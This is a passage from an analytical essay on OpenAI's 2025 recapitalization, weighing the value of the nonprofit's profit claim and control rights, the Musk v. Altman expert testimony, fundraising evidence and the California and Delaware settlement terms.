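The nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps was an economic right, so money could in principle have replaced it exactly. But the claim was hard to value because OpenAI published only the 100-fold cap for its first investors, not the caps it later negotiated with Microsoft and others. Before the restructuring, valuation experts could not tell Transformer whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. Chan Loui inferred from a tax filing that it was entitled to no more than half of future profits, which would have limited its share to $78.5 billion at OpenAI's valuation at the time.

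Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, made the best-known attempt to fill the gap. Levine (2025), in *Matt Levine's Money Stuff*, describes a "dumb simple model" of the company in which different investors are entitled to different slices of future profits. In October 2024 he had guessed that Microsoft could collect up to ten times its investment, or $137.5 billion. He said he did not know the real cap and had chosen a number that felt like the right order of magnitude. After investors had recovered their initial investments, Microsoft would take 49% of profits, employees 41%, other investors 8% and the nonprofit 2%. Microsoft would reach its cap when OpenAI's total profits came to about $272 billion, and all later profits would go to the nonprofit.

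Levine's assumptions make it possible to compare the old claim with the 26% stake:

| OpenAI's total future profits | Nonprofit's part under the old terms | 26% of the same profits |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | About $4 billion | $52 billion |
| $361 billion | About $94 billion | $94 billion |
| $500 billion | About $233 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | About $733 billion | $260 billion |

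On these numbers, the nonprofit gained from the exchange if OpenAI is moderately successful, but lost heavily if it becomes one of the most valuable companies in the world. The warrant would make up some of the loss, but only if OpenAI's value rises well above the one in the last row.

Days after the recapitalization, Mowshowitz estimated that the nonprofit had lost more than $250 billion, and he thought there was a plausible case for more than $500 billion. He left the full calculation to others, but his main assumptions were that the nonprofit had owned most of OpenAI's future profits, that OpenAI might soon go public at $1 trillion, and that most of its potential profits lay in futures where they exceeded that amount. His lower figure fits a company worth $1 trillion in which the nonprofit's share fell from just over half to 26%. The higher figure would require an original share of about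 three-quarters, close to the result in the last row of Levine's model. Mowshowitz counted only the economic loss and, for this purpose, assumed that the new control rights were as strong as the old ones.

Both estimates depend on the size of Microsoft's profit cap, which only insiders know. Levine assumed that the cap was ten times Microsoft's investment, but Chan Loui believed it was 100 times. With the higher cap, under Levine's model, the nonprofit would receive almost nothing until total profits reached about $2.8 trillion. At $1 trillion in total profits, its old claim would have been worth only about $20 billion, and it would have gained about $240 billion from the exchange. The public evidence on the caps is mixed. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects this evidence, cites a 2021 remark by Altman that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors,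 which favors Levine's guess. It also cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI has not acknowledged such an increase, but if the reports are true, a tenfold cap would have grown to more than 150-fold in 15 years, and the nonprofit might have waited a very long time for its money.

Uncertainty about OpenAI's future raises the value of the nonprofit's old claim, as Wiblin noticed. If OpenAI were sure to earn $200 billion, the claim would be worth almost nothing, but a 1% chance of $100 trillion would make it worth about $1 trillion. In a less extreme case, with a 10% chance of earning $5 trillion and a 90% chance of earning nothing, expected profits would be $500 billion, and 26% of that is $130 billion. The old claim would be worth about $470 billion on Levine's assumptions, and about $225 billion even if Microsoft's cap was 100-fold. Someone who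 thinks OpenAI has a small chance of enormous profits should therefore agree with Mowshowitz that the nonprofit gave up more than it got, leaving aside the value of the warrant. Chan Loui added that investors seemed to think so too, since they would not have bothered to argue about the cap if they had expected never to reach it.

Altman had reason to think such an outcome had become less likely. In a May 2025 letter, quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, he wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it seemed there might be "one dominant AGI effort". Several strong competitors would hold down each other's profits, which would reduce the value of a claim that pays only after one of them has earned a fortune. The attorneys general also hired their own financial advisers, who confirmed that the deal was fair to the nonprofit, according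 to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*. The advisers could presumably see the caps and the warrant's terms, so their opinion deserves more weight than an outsider's model. But they were assessing the price of economic rights, since the nonprofit was not selling its control rights for cash or shares.

### The expert witnesses in Musk v. Altman

The most detailed public argument over whether the nonprofit had received fair value took place in spring 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in federal court in Oakland. The jury rejected the suit. Musk's expert, David Schizer, a professor and former dean at Columbia Law School, testified mainly about how charities normally behave. He said that OpenAI's practices and governance were inconsistent with nonprofit customs, and that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly in its dealings with the business and with Microsoft.

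John Coates, a Harvard law professor whom OpenAI called to rebut Schizer, told the jury on 13 May that some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them, Local News Matters reported. Coates said he could not see how Schizer had reached one of his conclusions. He also harshly criticized a chart that Musk's side had shown.

Coates argued that a smaller share of a larger company can be worth more. He accepted that the nonprofit would own more of the business if it had never taken outside investment, but said he would rather have 30% of $200 billion than "a much larger share of a much smaller pie" (techyes, *John Coates, OpenAI's expert witness, is running a demolition derby*, 2026). Thirty percent of $200 billion is $60 billion, more than the whole of any company worth less than that. OpenAI's later growth also supports his case. The company was worth $852 billion by the time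 of the trial (Wang, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026), and 26% of that would be about $222 billion, although sales of new shares may have reduced the nonprofit's percentage.

The argument that a smaller share of a bigger pie is worth more depends on the size of the smaller pie. In the reported exchange, Coates gave a figure only for the larger one, so a version of his complaint about Schizer could be made against him. He was also defending the decision to take investors' money, which few critics of the 2024 plan disputed. Wiblin thought that OpenAI would have become irrelevant as a pure charity. To defend the end of nonprofit control in the same way, OpenAI would have to show that ending control, and not just taking outside investment, made the company larger. Even then, the growth would improve only the nonprofit's economic rights, because a 30 percent stake does not come with a matching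 share of the power to stop a product release.

Daniel Hemel, a tax law professor at New York University, looked at the 100 largest American charities and found that 92% had for-profit subsidiaries. He said a subsidiary could be far larger than its parent, as the $30 billion Hershey company is. He also said that in most of the cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has over its business.

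This answers the charge that OpenAI's structure was abnormal, but it has little bearing on selling control. The 92% includes charities whose subsidiaries simply earn them money as well as those whose subsidiaries are central to their purpose. The finding that OpenAI's nonprofit had more control than most could even support the critics' case, since a charity with an unusual amount of control has more to lose by giving it up.

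OpenAI had also listed Peter Frumkin, a scholar of philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania and Oxford, to testify about nonprofits that adopt partly commercial models to raise capital and attract staff. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman* (2026), Musk's lawyers asked the judge to limit OpenAI to one nonprofit expert, arguing that the testimony would be repetitive. Frumkin was not among the three experts OpenAI presented on the last day of testimony. The third, forensic accountant Louis Dudney, traced Musk's donations and found that OpenAI had spent all of them on the nonprofit's mission.

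Musk had asked that the defendants pay up to $134 billion, which he said should go to the charity. That sum is close to the value of the 26% stake, but it was a claim on the defendants' gains. Like the testimony, it doesn't show what control was worth to the mission.

### A calculation with invented numbers

To judge whether money can buy the influence that control gives, we have to compare what the nonprofit could achieve with each. The following example uses invented numbers to show the method.

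Suppose AGI might go wrong in a way that costs humanity $10 trillion, and that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI has a 5% chance of averting the loss. Control is then worth $500 billion to the mission. If a buyer offers $130 billion, and each dollar of grants does a dollar's worth of good for the same purpose, the directors should refuse. If the chance is only 0.5%, control is worth $50 billion and they should sell. At 1.3%, control is worth the same as the offer.

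Reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the chance that the nonprofit's control would avert the loss. Wiblin guessed in the interview that control gave the nonprofit "maybe a 20% chance or something" of directing the major decisions in the transition to AGI. If it did direct them, its decisions would have to avert the loss one time in four for the overall chance to be 5%, or one time in forty for it to be 0.5%. They would avert the loss only if the directors noticed the danger and acted, the company would not have acted without them, and no competitor caused the same harm anyway. Fried and Reiter's doubts about companies with guardians concern the first and third of these conditions, and the open letter's concession that a commercial company might build AGI responsibly concerns the second.

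The value of the money is just as uncertain. If the nonprofit could find good uses for only a tenth of the $130 billion, control would be the better choice at any chance of preventing the catastrophe above 0.13%. If every dollar of grants did five dollars' worth of good, perhaps by paying for safety research that every developer could use, control would need a chance of at least 6.5%. If the nonprofit spent everything on preventing the same catastrophe, the $10 trillion would no longer affect the choice, and the directors would only have to ask whether control or $130 billion in grants was more likely to prevent it.

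The size of the danger from AGI is a reason to care a great deal about whether the nonprofit keeps control or sells it, but does not by itself favor control. Encode's court brief called control priceless, arguing that OpenAI expected AGI to be built "exactly once" and thought money might then lose its value. If the possible loss is unlimited, a 0.5% chance of preventing it is worth more than any sum of money, whether that chance comes from control or from a grant. Encode's point about money losing its value is stronger. If money will be worth little after AGI, the nonprofit has to spend its payment beforehand, while control would be most useful when AGI arrives.

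Someone who holds the strict version of the argument would refuse to weigh money against control, as Kaus in *Queen of Angels* refused to weigh clinics against a hospital. On that view, a chance of only 0.5% would give the directors a reason to govern better but no right to sell.

### What the nonprofit could do with the money

So far the nonprofit has spent very little of its wealth. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. According to Ifeng, it then approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to early December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million dollars. A billion dollars is a lot for a philanthropy, but it is only about 0.6% of the nonprofit's $167 billion stake. OpenAI has also announced a $25 billion commitment, without a timetable, split between curing diseases and technical work on making society resilient to AI. Only the resilience work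 is aimed at how AGI turns out. The money to weigh against control is therefore much less than the stake is worth, at least for now.

The nonprofit could try to buy influence directly by investing in another AI developer. An OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz boasted in October 2025 that the nonprofit was worth only slightly less than the whole of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. But shares in Anthropic would not have given the nonprofit control of it. Alexander explained in early 2025 that a separate trust can choose three of Anthropic's five directors, though a large enough majority of shareholders can overrule the trust. The companies most concerned with safety are the most likely to have put control out of a buyer's reach, which supports the critics' claim that the nonprofit could not buy back a position like the one it had.

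Payment in OpenAI shares also ties the nonprofit's wealth to OpenAI's success until it sells them, which it has to do before it can make large grants. Not for Private Gain warned that the warrant in particular would give the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when the public needed caution, and that this could influence the committee that decides whether a model is safe to release. Payment of this kind can therefore make whatever control the nonprofit keeps less valuable.

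Although Mowshowitz was angry about the money, he thought the control rights the nonprofit kept were more important than its share of the profits, provided they lasted and the directors used them wisely. He also warned that an owner who gives up financial rights tends to lose control rights later.

If the board ever considers selling the control it still has, it will need a higher price than in 2024 for the sale to serve the nonprofit's purpose. The nonprofit reported only about $19 million in assets for 2022, so the first few billion dollars would have transformed what it could do. It now has $167 billion on paper and is giving away a small fraction of it, so another $100 billion would add much less to its influence over AGI than the first $100 billion could.

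## Whether OpenAI could raise enough capital under nonprofit control

In support of the 2024 plan, OpenAI claimed that it needed more money than investors would provide while the nonprofit was in charge. This argument did not depend on the price of the nonprofit's control. If the claim was true, the directors had to choose between a large block of shares and control of a company that was falling behind.

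How much OpenAI had to prove depended on whether giving up control changed the nonprofit's purpose or only its activities. For a change in activities, the directors needed an honest and reasonable belief that the company could not otherwise get the money. For a change in purpose, OpenAI needed a court's approval under the cy pres doctrine.

### Why "impracticable" was the only ground open to OpenAI

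Chan Loui ruled out three of the four grounds for cy pres, arguing that the nonprofit's purpose had not become unlawful, impossible or wasteful. Many people thought the purpose had become more important as AGI came closer.

The remaining ground was impracticability, which seems to cover a purpose that a charity could still pursue in theory, but not with any means it can realistically get. OpenAI's complaint about investors was of this kind. OpenAI would have had to prove that investors would not provide enough capital on any terms that kept the nonprofit in control. It would also have had to prove that the nonprofit could do little without that capital to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. A court could accept everything OpenAI said about investors and still reject the plan because the nonprofit had other ways to serve its purpose.

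### The competition argument

OpenAI had good evidence that it needed a lot of money. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, it said that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as the first GPT model two years earlier. By 2025 Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in a year, largely on computing for AI, and Google planned to spend $75 billion. Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion. These companies were also offering researchers very large pay packages.

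OpenAI's lawyers concluded that if OpenAI could not compete, a few powerful people and companies with no charitable mission might control AGI. This makes raising capital part of the mission, because if OpenAI fell behind, the public would lose the one leading developer that answered to a charity.

The lawyers were defending the revised plan, under which the nonprofit would stay in charge. Their argument works less well for the 2024 plan, which would have removed the nonprofit from control to keep OpenAI competitive. They also noted that xAI was a public benefit corporation without a charitable mission. The 2024 plan would have made OpenAI a public benefit corporation too. Its certificate would have named a better mission than xAI's, but no charity would have had the power to enforce it.

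It is also unclear how much nonprofit control had held OpenAI back. Chan Loui cited an estimate that OpenAI attracted more than $20 billion under the 2019 structure, even though it had warned investors to think of their money as a donation. Microsoft alone committed up to $13 billion. Nonprofit control may even have helped OpenAI recruit. The lawyers quoted former employees who had called the structure "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent", but elsewhere in the letter the lawyers complained that OpenAI could not offer employees ordinary shares.

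### What investors asked for

The most direct evidence comes from the same letter, in which OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds, and that those who invested had made their money conditional on "near-term structure changes". In *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, Lovely took this as an admission that OpenAI's unusual governance had put investors off.

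The lawyers attributed the refusals to OpenAI's structure, which they said did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". This is a complaint about economic rights, not control, and a company can sell ordinary shares while a charity controls it. But the lawyers were asking the attorney general to approve a plan that kept the nonprofit in control, so they had a reason not to blame its control for the refusals.

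Lovely also thought the passage contradicted a Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was "oversubscribed", meaning that investors offered more than OpenAI wanted to take. Both accounts could be true, since many investors can refuse while others offer more than enough. The refusals matter to the cy pres test only if OpenAI ended up short of money. But the Bloomberg report does not prove that OpenAI could have raised the same sum on the old terms, because investors in that round expected the nonprofit to lose control.

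The next round had more specific conditions. In April 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. According to Chan Loui, OpenAI might have had to return $20 billion if it did not become a fully for-profit business by the end of the year. Lovely wrote that the Japanese investment group SoftBank had put in $30 billion and could take back $10 billion. The figures may differ because Chan Loui described the whole round and Lovely only SoftBank's part of it.

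Losing $20 billion would have hurt OpenAI badly, but it would have kept the other $20 billion, roughly as much as it had raised under the 2019 structure until then. Whether that was enough depends on how closely OpenAI had to match rivals that were spending three times as much each year.

The timing also weakens the April conditions as evidence. OpenAI had announced in December 2024 that it intended to end the nonprofit's control, so any investor negotiating a few months later had good reason to write that plan into the contract, even if they would have invested without it. The board would have had to tell investors that control was not for sale to learn what they would have refused.

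In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but that the profit cap would go. SoftBank, OpenAI's largest new investor, had the right to object because the business would not become independent of the nonprofit as planned. Instead, its finance chief said on an earnings call that from SoftBank's point of view "nothing has really changed". This is consistent with Fried and Reiter's account that SoftBank had made new funding conditional on replacing the capped company with an uncapped one. SoftBank seems to have cared more about the cap than about who appointed the directors.

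However, investors reportedly balked at nonprofit control after the board dismissed Altman in 2023. Lovely also suggested that the May announcement reassured them partly because the nonprofit would no longer manage the business directly. It would instead be a shareholder that could hire and fire directors, an arrangement investors know well. Investors probably insisted on removing the cap and wanted some protection against another sudden dismissal, but did not need the nonprofit to give up all its power.

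Investors who dislike nonprofit control can ask for a lower price instead of refusing to invest. If they valued OpenAI at $300 billion without nonprofit control and $240 billion with it, including the new money in both cases, OpenAI would have to sell 16.7% of the company instead of 13.3% to raise $40 billion. Existing shareholders would be worse off, but a charity whose purpose comes before profit should be willing to accept that. Nonprofit control makes fundraising impracticable only if the discount is so large that no sale of shares could raise enough.

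### Whether falling behind would defeat the purpose

The critics did not think OpenAI's purpose would have failed if it could not raise enough capital to keep up, because that purpose is for AGI to benefit humanity, whoever builds it. According to Chan Loui, AI experts who fear that AGI could be catastrophic argued that OpenAI could continue "at a reduced, more thoughtful pace", and that the nonprofit structure was meant to allow this. On this view, slowing down for lack of capital would not be a reason to abandon the structure.

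By September 2026 Altman had accepted part of this reasoning. He backed a call from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, for AI companies to slow their development of increasingly powerful models, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). But if OpenAI slowed down without the other leading companies, less cautious competitors could overtake it, and the public might get AGI just as soon from someone else.

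OpenAI's reply relies on its Charter, which says it must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence what AGI does to society. How persuasive this is depends on how far nonprofit control would put OpenAI behind the leading company. A company a few months behind still has expert staff, large computers and a strong influence on how the industry behaves. If OpenAI falls further behind every year, the nonprofit will eventually be making safety decisions about models that hardly anyone uses. An impracticability argument would need an estimate of how much nonprofit control would slow the company down, which OpenAI's lawyers did not give the attorney general.

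The critics could also point to the Charter's pledge to help a safety-minded rival. If the nonprofit could not afford to keep up, it could serve its purpose through another company. But the longer it waited, the less it would have to offer, and once OpenAI had run out of money, it would have little left that a leading developer wanted. OpenAI's employees might also refuse to go along, since about 700 of the 770 threatened to leave for Microsoft when the board dismissed Altman.

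The pledge to help a rival would be most useful while OpenAI was still near the front, which is also when the nonprofit could get the highest price for its control. A board that foresaw a shortage of capital would therefore have had to compare selling control with both letting OpenAI decline and helping a rival. OpenAI did not mention that last option in its letter.

The argument that a charity has little influence without a leading developer also counts against the sale, because OpenAI's nonprofit would not have controlled any developer afterward. The argument supports selling only if control was about to lose its value to the mission anyway and investors would still pay well to remove it. That is possible, but directors in that position should first have tried giving up less, for example by removing the profit cap and keeping control.

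### Why investors might fear the nonprofit's directors

Fried and Reiter best explain why nonprofit control could itself worry investors. They use the term "mission guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can overrule investors for the sake of a mission. At OpenAI, the mission guardians are the nonprofit's directors.

Company directors usually pay attention to investors because shareholders can replace them and because their pay often rises with the share price. Neither applies to guardians. A company also cannot design a similar reward for pursuing the mission well, since profit is easy to measure and benefit to society is not. Most scholars who study such companies expect guardians to do too little, because they will give in to investors, founders and employees who want to make money. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, a danger they call "Ben &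 Jerry's risk". Because guardians answer to nobody, they can take a drastic step that costs investors a fortune and sets back their own cause.

At the ice cream company, the guardians held nine of the eleven board seats and chose their own successors. Unilever owned all the shares, appointed the chief executive and controlled the finances. The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. The guardians say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

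After the board's 2021 announcement about Israel, Unilever's shares quickly lost almost $10 billion in value, although the company also published disappointing results around that time. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments. The guardians sued Unilever twice. By the end of 2025, Unilever had moved its ice cream brands into a separate company.

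The twenty quiet years are worrying for an investor in OpenAI because nobody who bought into the arrangement in 2000 could have guessed what a later board would do. Good relations with OpenAI's current directors are a poor guide to how their successors will act. The possible loss at OpenAI is also much larger. During the crisis of November 2023, one director told a senior manager that the "destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission".

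OpenAI cannot easily reassure investors by pointing to other companies that charities control. Its lawyers compared it to Mozilla, but the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company, so there are no outside investors. Hershey and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk do have outside investors, but the foundations that control them mainly want income for a school or for medical research, so their interests generally match those of other shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, may have to give up profits to carry out its mission.

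Anthropic instead lets a large majority of shareholders overrule the trust that appoints most of its directors (now four of seven). Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch". Anthropic has not disclosed how large the majority must be. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors will evidently put enormous sums into a company whose trustees choose most of the board, at least when they can remove those trustees in an emergency.

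OpenAI's nonprofit could have offered its investors a similar power. That would have been a smaller concession than the 2024 plan, but still a serious one. Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch makes it harder for guardians to pursue their mission. They expect shareholders to use it mainly when guardians seem unreasonable, and not when humanity is clearly in danger. The hard cases are those where directors see a serious danger and investors do not.

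All this helps OpenAI show that investors had a rational reason to dislike nonprofit control, but it does not show that they would have refused to buy shares.

### Fundraising since the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI raised far more money after the 2025 recapitalization than before it. Its March 2026 round drew $122 billion in commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That is about three times the size of the April 2025 round. On 8 June 2026, the company said it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering, ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported. Investors valued it at $852 billion by then, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

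| Funding round | Amount | Valuation | Nonprofit's control | Profit cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $40 billion, partly conditional | $300 billion | Full, but OpenAI planned to end it | In force, but OpenAI planned to end it |
| March 2026 | $122 billion in commitments | $852 billion by June | Power to appoint and replace directors | None |
| Autumn 2026, still open in December | About $11 billion of a planned $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Power to appoint and replace directors | None |

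OpenAI therefore did not need to end nonprofit control completely to raise enormous amounts of capital. But the profit cap was removed at the same time as the nonprofit's control was narrowed, so the later funding rounds cannot show how much each change contributed. Those rounds also took place in a booming market for AI companies, which might have raised OpenAI's valuation under almost any structure.

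How strongly these rounds count against OpenAI's argument depends on how much control the nonprofit kept. Fried and Reiter think it kept nearly all of it. They consider the new structure very similar to the old one apart from the cap, because the nonprofit's directors choose the company's board and the company must put the mission ahead of profit on safety matters. If they are right, investors paid record prices for shares in a company that a charity could still stop from making money. But when OpenAI outlined the arrangement in May 2025, Tyler Whitmer of Not for Private Gain told Lovely that it was "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit had before. If Whitmer's assessment is correct, investors may have bought shares because the nonprofit's control had become too weak to worry them.

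If the recapitalization weakened the nonprofit's control as much as some critics say, they can't easily use OpenAI's later success to show that it could have raised enough capital under real nonprofit control.

Investors may also have accepted the nonprofit's powers because they did not expect it to use them. Fried and Reiter think another crisis like the one in 2023 is unlikely soon. New directors have replaced most of the old ones, and OpenAI presumably chose them expecting them to behave differently. Competitors have caught up, so holding back OpenAI would do less good, and its engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. The nonprofit also has its own large stake to consider. If so, the March round reflects investors' confidence in the present directors, and a board that began to use its powers forcefully might find it harder to raise money.

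Each of these explanations weakens the case for the 2024 plan. Whether investors thought the nonprofit's control was strong, weakened or unlikely to be used, they did not require OpenAI to abolish it. A court considering the plan would have had good reason to ask why OpenAI needed to abolish that control. However, this record does not prove that OpenAI could have raised $122 billion with the profit cap in place and the nonprofit managing the business directly, as it did before October 2025.

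OpenAI has had more trouble raising money since the autumn of 2026. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. When investors offered less than it wanted, it reduced its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* reported that some investors cut their commitments before a deadline at the end of October, and that the investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the round. By early December OpenAI had secured about $11 billion. Faisal, citing the Financial Times, wrote that one financial adviser had found no wealthy clients who were interested.

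Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* that backers were worried about OpenAI's valuation, and Faisal added that they were also worried about its growing need for cash. OpenAI is seeking a valuation about 47% higher than its valuation in June. Some investors may be applying a discount for nonprofit control without saying so, but these reports do not support the claim that nonprofit control keeps them away.

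OpenAI has also delayed its public offering. In September Altman ruled out an offering in 2026, citing safety. He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and denied that market conditions were to blame, as Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. OpenAI now expects to list its shares in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). If safety was the reason, OpenAI has put its mission ahead of a major chance to raise money, as the critics said it could afford to do. But the weak demand for its private shares later that autumn suggests that market conditions may have been the reason.

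A public offering would test investors' attitude to nonprofit control more directly than the private rounds have. OpenAI would have to explain how its nonprofit can affect shareholders, and funds that invest the public's money would decide what to pay for the shares. Before its own listing, the company that took over Ben & Jerry's warned investors that the brand's governance might harm the company's reputation and operations.

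## What the attorneys general and a federal court decided

The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent more than a year examining OpenAI's plans, while Musk's lawsuit moved toward trial in a federal court in Oakland. The attorneys general required OpenAI to keep an important part of the nonprofit's control but let it give up the rest. In Musk's case, the jury found that he had sued too late. No court or regulator has ruled on whether the nonprofit could sell its control for a fair price.

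### The reversal of May 2025

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review of OpenAI's plans on 9 October 2024 because of news reports, more than two months before OpenAI announced the plans. In the talks that followed, lawyers for the two states argued that OpenAI's public mission had to survive the restructuring, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). Their objection was about what the nonprofit would do, so giving it more shares would not have resolved it.

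On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. In a letter to employees that OpenAI published that day, Altman wrote that the new plan "is not a sale". OpenAI therefore no longer had to show that shares could make up for control the nonprofit kept, but it had not explained what that control would consist of.

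A week later, Not for Private Gain (2025) sent the attorneys general a follow-up letter about this gap. Michael Dorff of UCLA was among its five signers. Because OpenAI had published few details, the signers worked out what powers the nonprofit would have by default as the controlling shareholder of a Delaware PBC. They concluded that it would have much less power than before.

Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit managed the business through a company it owned. A corporation's shareholders, by contrast, elect the directors, can sometimes remove them, and vote on major transactions such as a merger, but do not manage the corporation. The signers quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's statement that a majority of the votes "does not in itself place a shareholder in a position of active control".

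Even if the nonprofit had chosen every director of the PBC, they might still have made decisions it opposed. A PBC's directors have to balance profit against the mission, so if releasing a model would be very profitable and somewhat bad for the mission, they might honestly decide that their duty was to release it. The nonprofit could dismiss them, but their replacements would have the same duty and might reach the same decision. The 2019 operating agreement avoided this problem by putting the mission first for everyone.

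The change would also have weakened the attorneys general. Their authority over charities covers the nonprofit's directors, so they can protect the mission only as far as those directors control the business. Where the directors lacked control, only the PBC's larger shareholders could enforce its public benefit, and the signers knew of no reported case in which shareholders had done so since Delaware created PBCs more than a decade earlier.

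The signers asked for a clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that put the mission and the Charter above every other interest. They also wanted either the nonprofit or another independent body to enforce the clause. If it was the nonprofit, it had to have at least its old powers, including the power to dismiss executives as well as directors. These requests are a useful standard for judging the settlement.

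### What the nonprofit kept and what it gave up

The settlement consists of two documents. OpenAI and Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on 28 October, the day OpenAI completed the recapitalization. By Not for Private Gain's count, the documents contain 20 concessions from OpenAI, most of which appear in both.

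| Power or right | 2019 structure | Since October 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing who runs the business | The nonprofit's board ran it | The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them; a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove some | Mostly kept |
| Safety and security decisions | Mission before profit | Mission only | Kept |
| Halting a model release | The nonprofit's board | A committee of the nonprofit's board | Kept |
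| Selling the company or changing its mission | The nonprofit | The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval | Kept as a veto |
| All other business decisions | The nonprofit's board, with the mission first | The PBC's board, which balances mission and profit | Given up |
| Governing AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | Given up, except on safety |
| Profits above the cap | The nonprofit's | No cap; the nonprofit has 26% of the shares and a warrant | Exchanged for shares |
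| Attorneys general's oversight | Everything the nonprofit managed | The nonprofit's remaining powers and the settlement's conditions | Narrower, but more detailed |

The most important thing the nonprofit kept is a safety rule in the PBC's certificate. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, the rule requires directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". This is stricter than the 2019 operating agreement, which only gave the mission precedence over profit, but it covers far fewer decisions.

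It is unclear how many decisions the rule covers. Everything the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does counts as a safety and security matter, but the memorandum does not define the term generally. Not for Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where profit and the mission might also conflict. But Wiblin, interviewing Tyler Whitmer for 80,000 Hours in November 2025, said that if the SSC's members could decide for themselves what counted as safety and security, there would be almost no limit to the conditions they could put on OpenAI's releases. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interpreted "safety and security", according to Not for Private Gain (2026).

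The SSC has four members, all directors of the nonprofit. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require safety measures or stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The PBC also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings. Many of the committee's powers come from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024 and has not published.

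The nonprofit also needs information and staff to exercise control. Under the memorandum, the PBC must give it the employees, research, AI models and other support it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. The nonprofit's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. These terms partly answer Wiblin's point that a board with control can hire its own staff and insist on being in the room, although the board has to ask for the support.

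The nonprofit gave up general management of the company, so its board can no longer directly decide what OpenAI charges, which partners it works with or how fast it expands. It also lost the direct power to dismiss the chief executive, which it used in 2023. The follow-up letter had asked for a right to remove executives, but the memorandum doesn't contain one, so the nonprofit would have to work through the PBC's directors. For now this makes little practical difference, because almost the same people sit on both boards.

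The nonprofit also lost its special claim to AGI. Microsoft's license used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI if that was best for humanity. Under the October 2025 terms, the PBC could sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that this was the part of the settlement where the public simply lost. Not for Private Gain's November statement called it a "poignant loss" but acknowledged that nonprofit governance of AGI would be hard to reconcile with a public offering.

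This was closer to the nonprofit's purpose clause, which is only about AGI, than anything else the nonprofit gave up. Neither document gives a price for it, and the shares the nonprofit received replaced its old claim on profits.

The PBC must publish the Charter as the principles by which it will carry out the mission, which a lawyer in Jennings's office called "one of the key concessions that we got". The Charter includes a pledge to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and help it. However, Not for Private Gain pointed out that the pledge is not in the PBC's certificate, where it would legally bind the company.

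The critics got about half of what they asked for in the follow-up letter. The PBC's directors have to put the mission first only on safety and security issues. The nonprofit can remove them, but other shareholders can too.

### Class N stock and whether the nonprofit can sell it

The nonprofit holds two kinds of stock in the PBC. Its ordinary shares are an investment, and its Class N stock carries the power to appoint the PBC's directors. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) pointed out that the nonprofit could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, and they wanted securities regulators to make sure investors knew this before any public offering.

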